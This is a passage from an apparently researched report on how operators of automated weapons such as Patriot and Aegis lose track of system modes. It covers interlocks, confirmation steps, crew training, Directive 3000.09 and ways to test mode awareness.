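Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave people in a shooting simulation an aid that could recognize friendly soldiers but labeled everyone else "unknown". People who were told how reliable the "unknown" label was made decisions that better reflected its reliability than people who had to work it out themselves. If the result also applies aboard ship, showing Gettysburg's officers the IFF set's recent failure rate might have made them more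 cautious about a missing reply.

Both experiments used volunteers in a laboratory. Trained crews know more about their equipment, so they might make fewer errors. But they may also have years of experience in which the aid was right, which could make their errors harder to correct.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model spots hazards at sea and picks a safe maneuver to use until a person on shore takes over. Five operators thought aloud while supervising it, and the researchers sorted their comments under headings that included trust and mode awareness. Five people can reveal what operators want to know during a handover, but they are too few to show how often operators lose track of whether the AI or a person is steering.

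### Blocking and confirming commands

Designers can also make the system reject dangerous commands. Sarter and Woods call these safeguards forcing functions. In their account, the system can prevent a user from entering an impossible command, ignore it, or prompt the user to clarify what they are trying to do.

One objection to having a machine query commands is that it needs information about the user's intention. Without this, it has to query almost every command and will interrupt at the wrong times. Patriot's "ready" order is a hard case, because a director could give it intending to fire or only to prepare.

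Interlocks are best suited to cases where the settings themselves conflict, because the designer does not have to guess what the operator intends. The Chin Chiang's console detected that one selected position had a simulation device and the other a real missile. No ordinary attack requires that combination, so the console could have blocked the launch regardless of what Kao intended. A mismatch between the Predator's levers was just as easy to detect automatically. The crew may still need an override in case a sensor is wrong.

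Aircraft makers differ on whether pilots should be able to override automated limits. As Kahn and colleagues explain, Airbus uses hard limits that stop a pilot from exceeding what the aircraft can safely do, while Boeing prefers soft limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. Both companies have good safety records, so their records do not show which approach is better. On a warship, a hard limit suits a launch from a pier better than a launch during an attack.

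Confirmation steps are weaker safeguards than interlocks, and a confirmation step did not stop Kao. He would have learned something new from a message such as "missile 3 is live", but a crew that sees the same message in every drill will eventually click through it without reading it.

Confirmations also take time. A missile like those that hit Stark covers more than half a mile in three seconds. Phalanx opens fire at only about two miles, so a three-second confirmation would use up over a quarter of that distance. Asking for confirmation when the crew selects automatic mode would usually delay firing much less, because the crew can often select it before any missile appears. But that earlier confirmation would not protect a friendly jet that arrives an hour later, after the crew has forgotten that the system is in automatic mode.

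Another idea, "management by consent", requires every member of the team, human and machine, to agree to each input. It would keep everyone informed, but Sarter and Woods doubted it made sense, since automation and teamwork are supposed to reduce work. A crew could require this agreement only for a few commands, such as a change of engagement mode or a transfer of control.

### Training for rare situations

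Sarter and Woods proposed that pilots practice applying their knowledge of the automation to realistic situations and shifting attention quickly. They did not want training to just add more facts, because pilots could already recite facts that they failed to use. They also warned that well-designed automation handles routine work well, so operators rarely meet the situations they most need to prepare for.

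In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguish routine expertise, which is enough for Patriot crews when everything works, from adaptive expertise, which they need when the automation is unreliable or the situation is confusing. Crews need routine expertise first. To build adaptive expertise, they need difficult scenarios, clear standards, and detailed feedback afterward.

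Hawley and colleagues call the operator's position a "Catch-22". The military automates a task because it thinks a machine can do it better than a person, then relies on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Training can make monitoring easier, but it cannot make people tireless. Hawley and colleagues also list short training, frequent job changes and soldiers' motivation as obstacles to developing expertise.

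The Army was still working on the problem eight years later, when Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on Patriot in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*. They found three recurring concerns: limited expertise with automation, fading skills, and poor communication within crews. They argued that the Army's usual way of planning training, which breaks a job into individual tasks, pays too little attention to decisions and coordination. An order like "bring your launchers to ready" is simple as a task, but it is hard to know what it will do at a battery in another mode.

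Cobb and colleagues recommended adding analyses of teamwork and expert skill, and the Air Defense School agreed to try this on part of Patriot training. Their report is a plan, so it does not show that crews trained this way make fewer mistakes. Hawley and colleagues did not compare training programs either. The case for realistic training is strong because crews in several accidents lacked basic knowledge, but these reports do not show how much practice is enough or how long its effects last.

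Software updates can make old training wrong. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand, with new qualifications after a major change where necessary. They cite Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars as a warning. The company sent the cars software with more prominent alerts for drivers using Autosteer, but drivers did not have to read the instructions or pass a test. By April 2024 regulators were investigating whether the recall had worked. A navy can order its crews to retrain, but only if someone tells it that a mode now behaves differently.

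### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

The Army and Navy have used similar automation in different ways. In a November 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organization can encourage or discourage trust in a machine. The table lists the two systems' equivalent settings.

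| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| System identifies tracks | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track "doctrines" |
| System selects threats, crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
| System fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

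In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the system applies automatically. The IFF doctrine queries aircraft in a chosen area, the identification doctrine assigns identities, and the drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like clutter. A crew can switch on any combination, so Aegis has eight possible settings, compared with two for Patriot. An operator who forgets that the drop-track doctrine is on could take a filtered screen to mean that no aircraft are present.

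According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Rote training and success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged this reliance, as did 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified sailors worked on identifying each track, and a 1991 manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach prevents every accident, and the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show this. Their larger claim, that each service's policies shaped how its crews used automation, is plausible but harder to establish from this comparison. In 2003, Patriot had small crews and was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, while a cruiser has a whole room of people and many other tasks. Those differences could produce different habits even under identical policies.

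The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it does not show what that crew had learned, and the Navy may have written it with the accident in mind. It is also less cautious than it first appears, because its rule when time is short and no correct reply arrives is that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The Navy's inquiry does not fully support this claim, because the Mode 3 reply Aegis recorded could also have come from a military aircraft.

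Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet a month after the CSET report came out. Investigators faulted the ship's Aegis crew for relying too much on its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting Navy bias toward human judgment. A fairer test would give Army and Navy crews the same scenarios, faults and time to decide.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This strengthens the case that someone approved the shot at the Tornado.

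### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, first appeared in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that give feedback on the system's status, and that provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These rules cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

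The policy aims in part to prevent unintended engagements. The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The missile strike on the Taiwanese fishing boat would be a clear example if the same policy applied in Taiwan.

The requirements address the right problems, but a poor design could still appear to meet them. The McCain's screens correctly showed which station controlled the steering, but in small green text that nobody noticed. The text did provide feedback on status, and an inspector who knew where to look might well have approved it.

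Outside checks on the policy are also limited. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version did not radically change the previous one. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and fielding, but the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed one.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum that June ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. The interface rules described here come from the 2023 text and could change in a revision.

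CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and munitions that carry out the attack. This matters for mode awareness because a crew may set the engagement mode in that software. If officials treat only the drone as the weapon, they could check its controls thoroughly and overlook the screen where someone authorizes a hundred drones to fire. The existing definition depends on what a system does, so it arguably covers such software already, but explicit wording would be clearer.

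### MIL-STD-1472H and what the rules leave unmeasured

MIL-STD-1472H, issued in 2020, is the Defense Department's general standard for designing equipment around the people who use it. It calls for designs that show users which mode is active, protect important controls from accidental use, and require confirmation before actions with serious consequences. It applies to far more equipment than Directive 3000.09 and gives designers more practical detail. But contractors generally have to follow it only if their contract requires it, and a program can tailor the standard.

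Neither document sets a pass mark for mode awareness. A useful pass mark would specify how many trained operators must be able to name the current mode, predict what a command will do, and notice an unexpected change within a set time. It would also specify how long after training, and at what hour of a night watch, they must still be able to do this.

Mode awareness is difficult to measure. Testers can freeze a simulation and ask operators questions, though the questions may remind them of things they had forgotten. Sarter and Woods preferred scenarios with events that operators with good mode awareness would handle differently from those without it. For a Patriot crew, testers could change the engagement mode between shifts, introduce a doubtful track, and see whether anyone checks the mode before giving the "ready" order. They could then ask the crew members which mode they had believed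 the system was in.

Such tests need many crews because the dangerous mistakes are rare. If all 20 crews in a test pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 crews with no failures. Few militaries have that many crews for one weapon, so testers would have to run each crew through many different surprises, and crews would be less surprised by the later ones.
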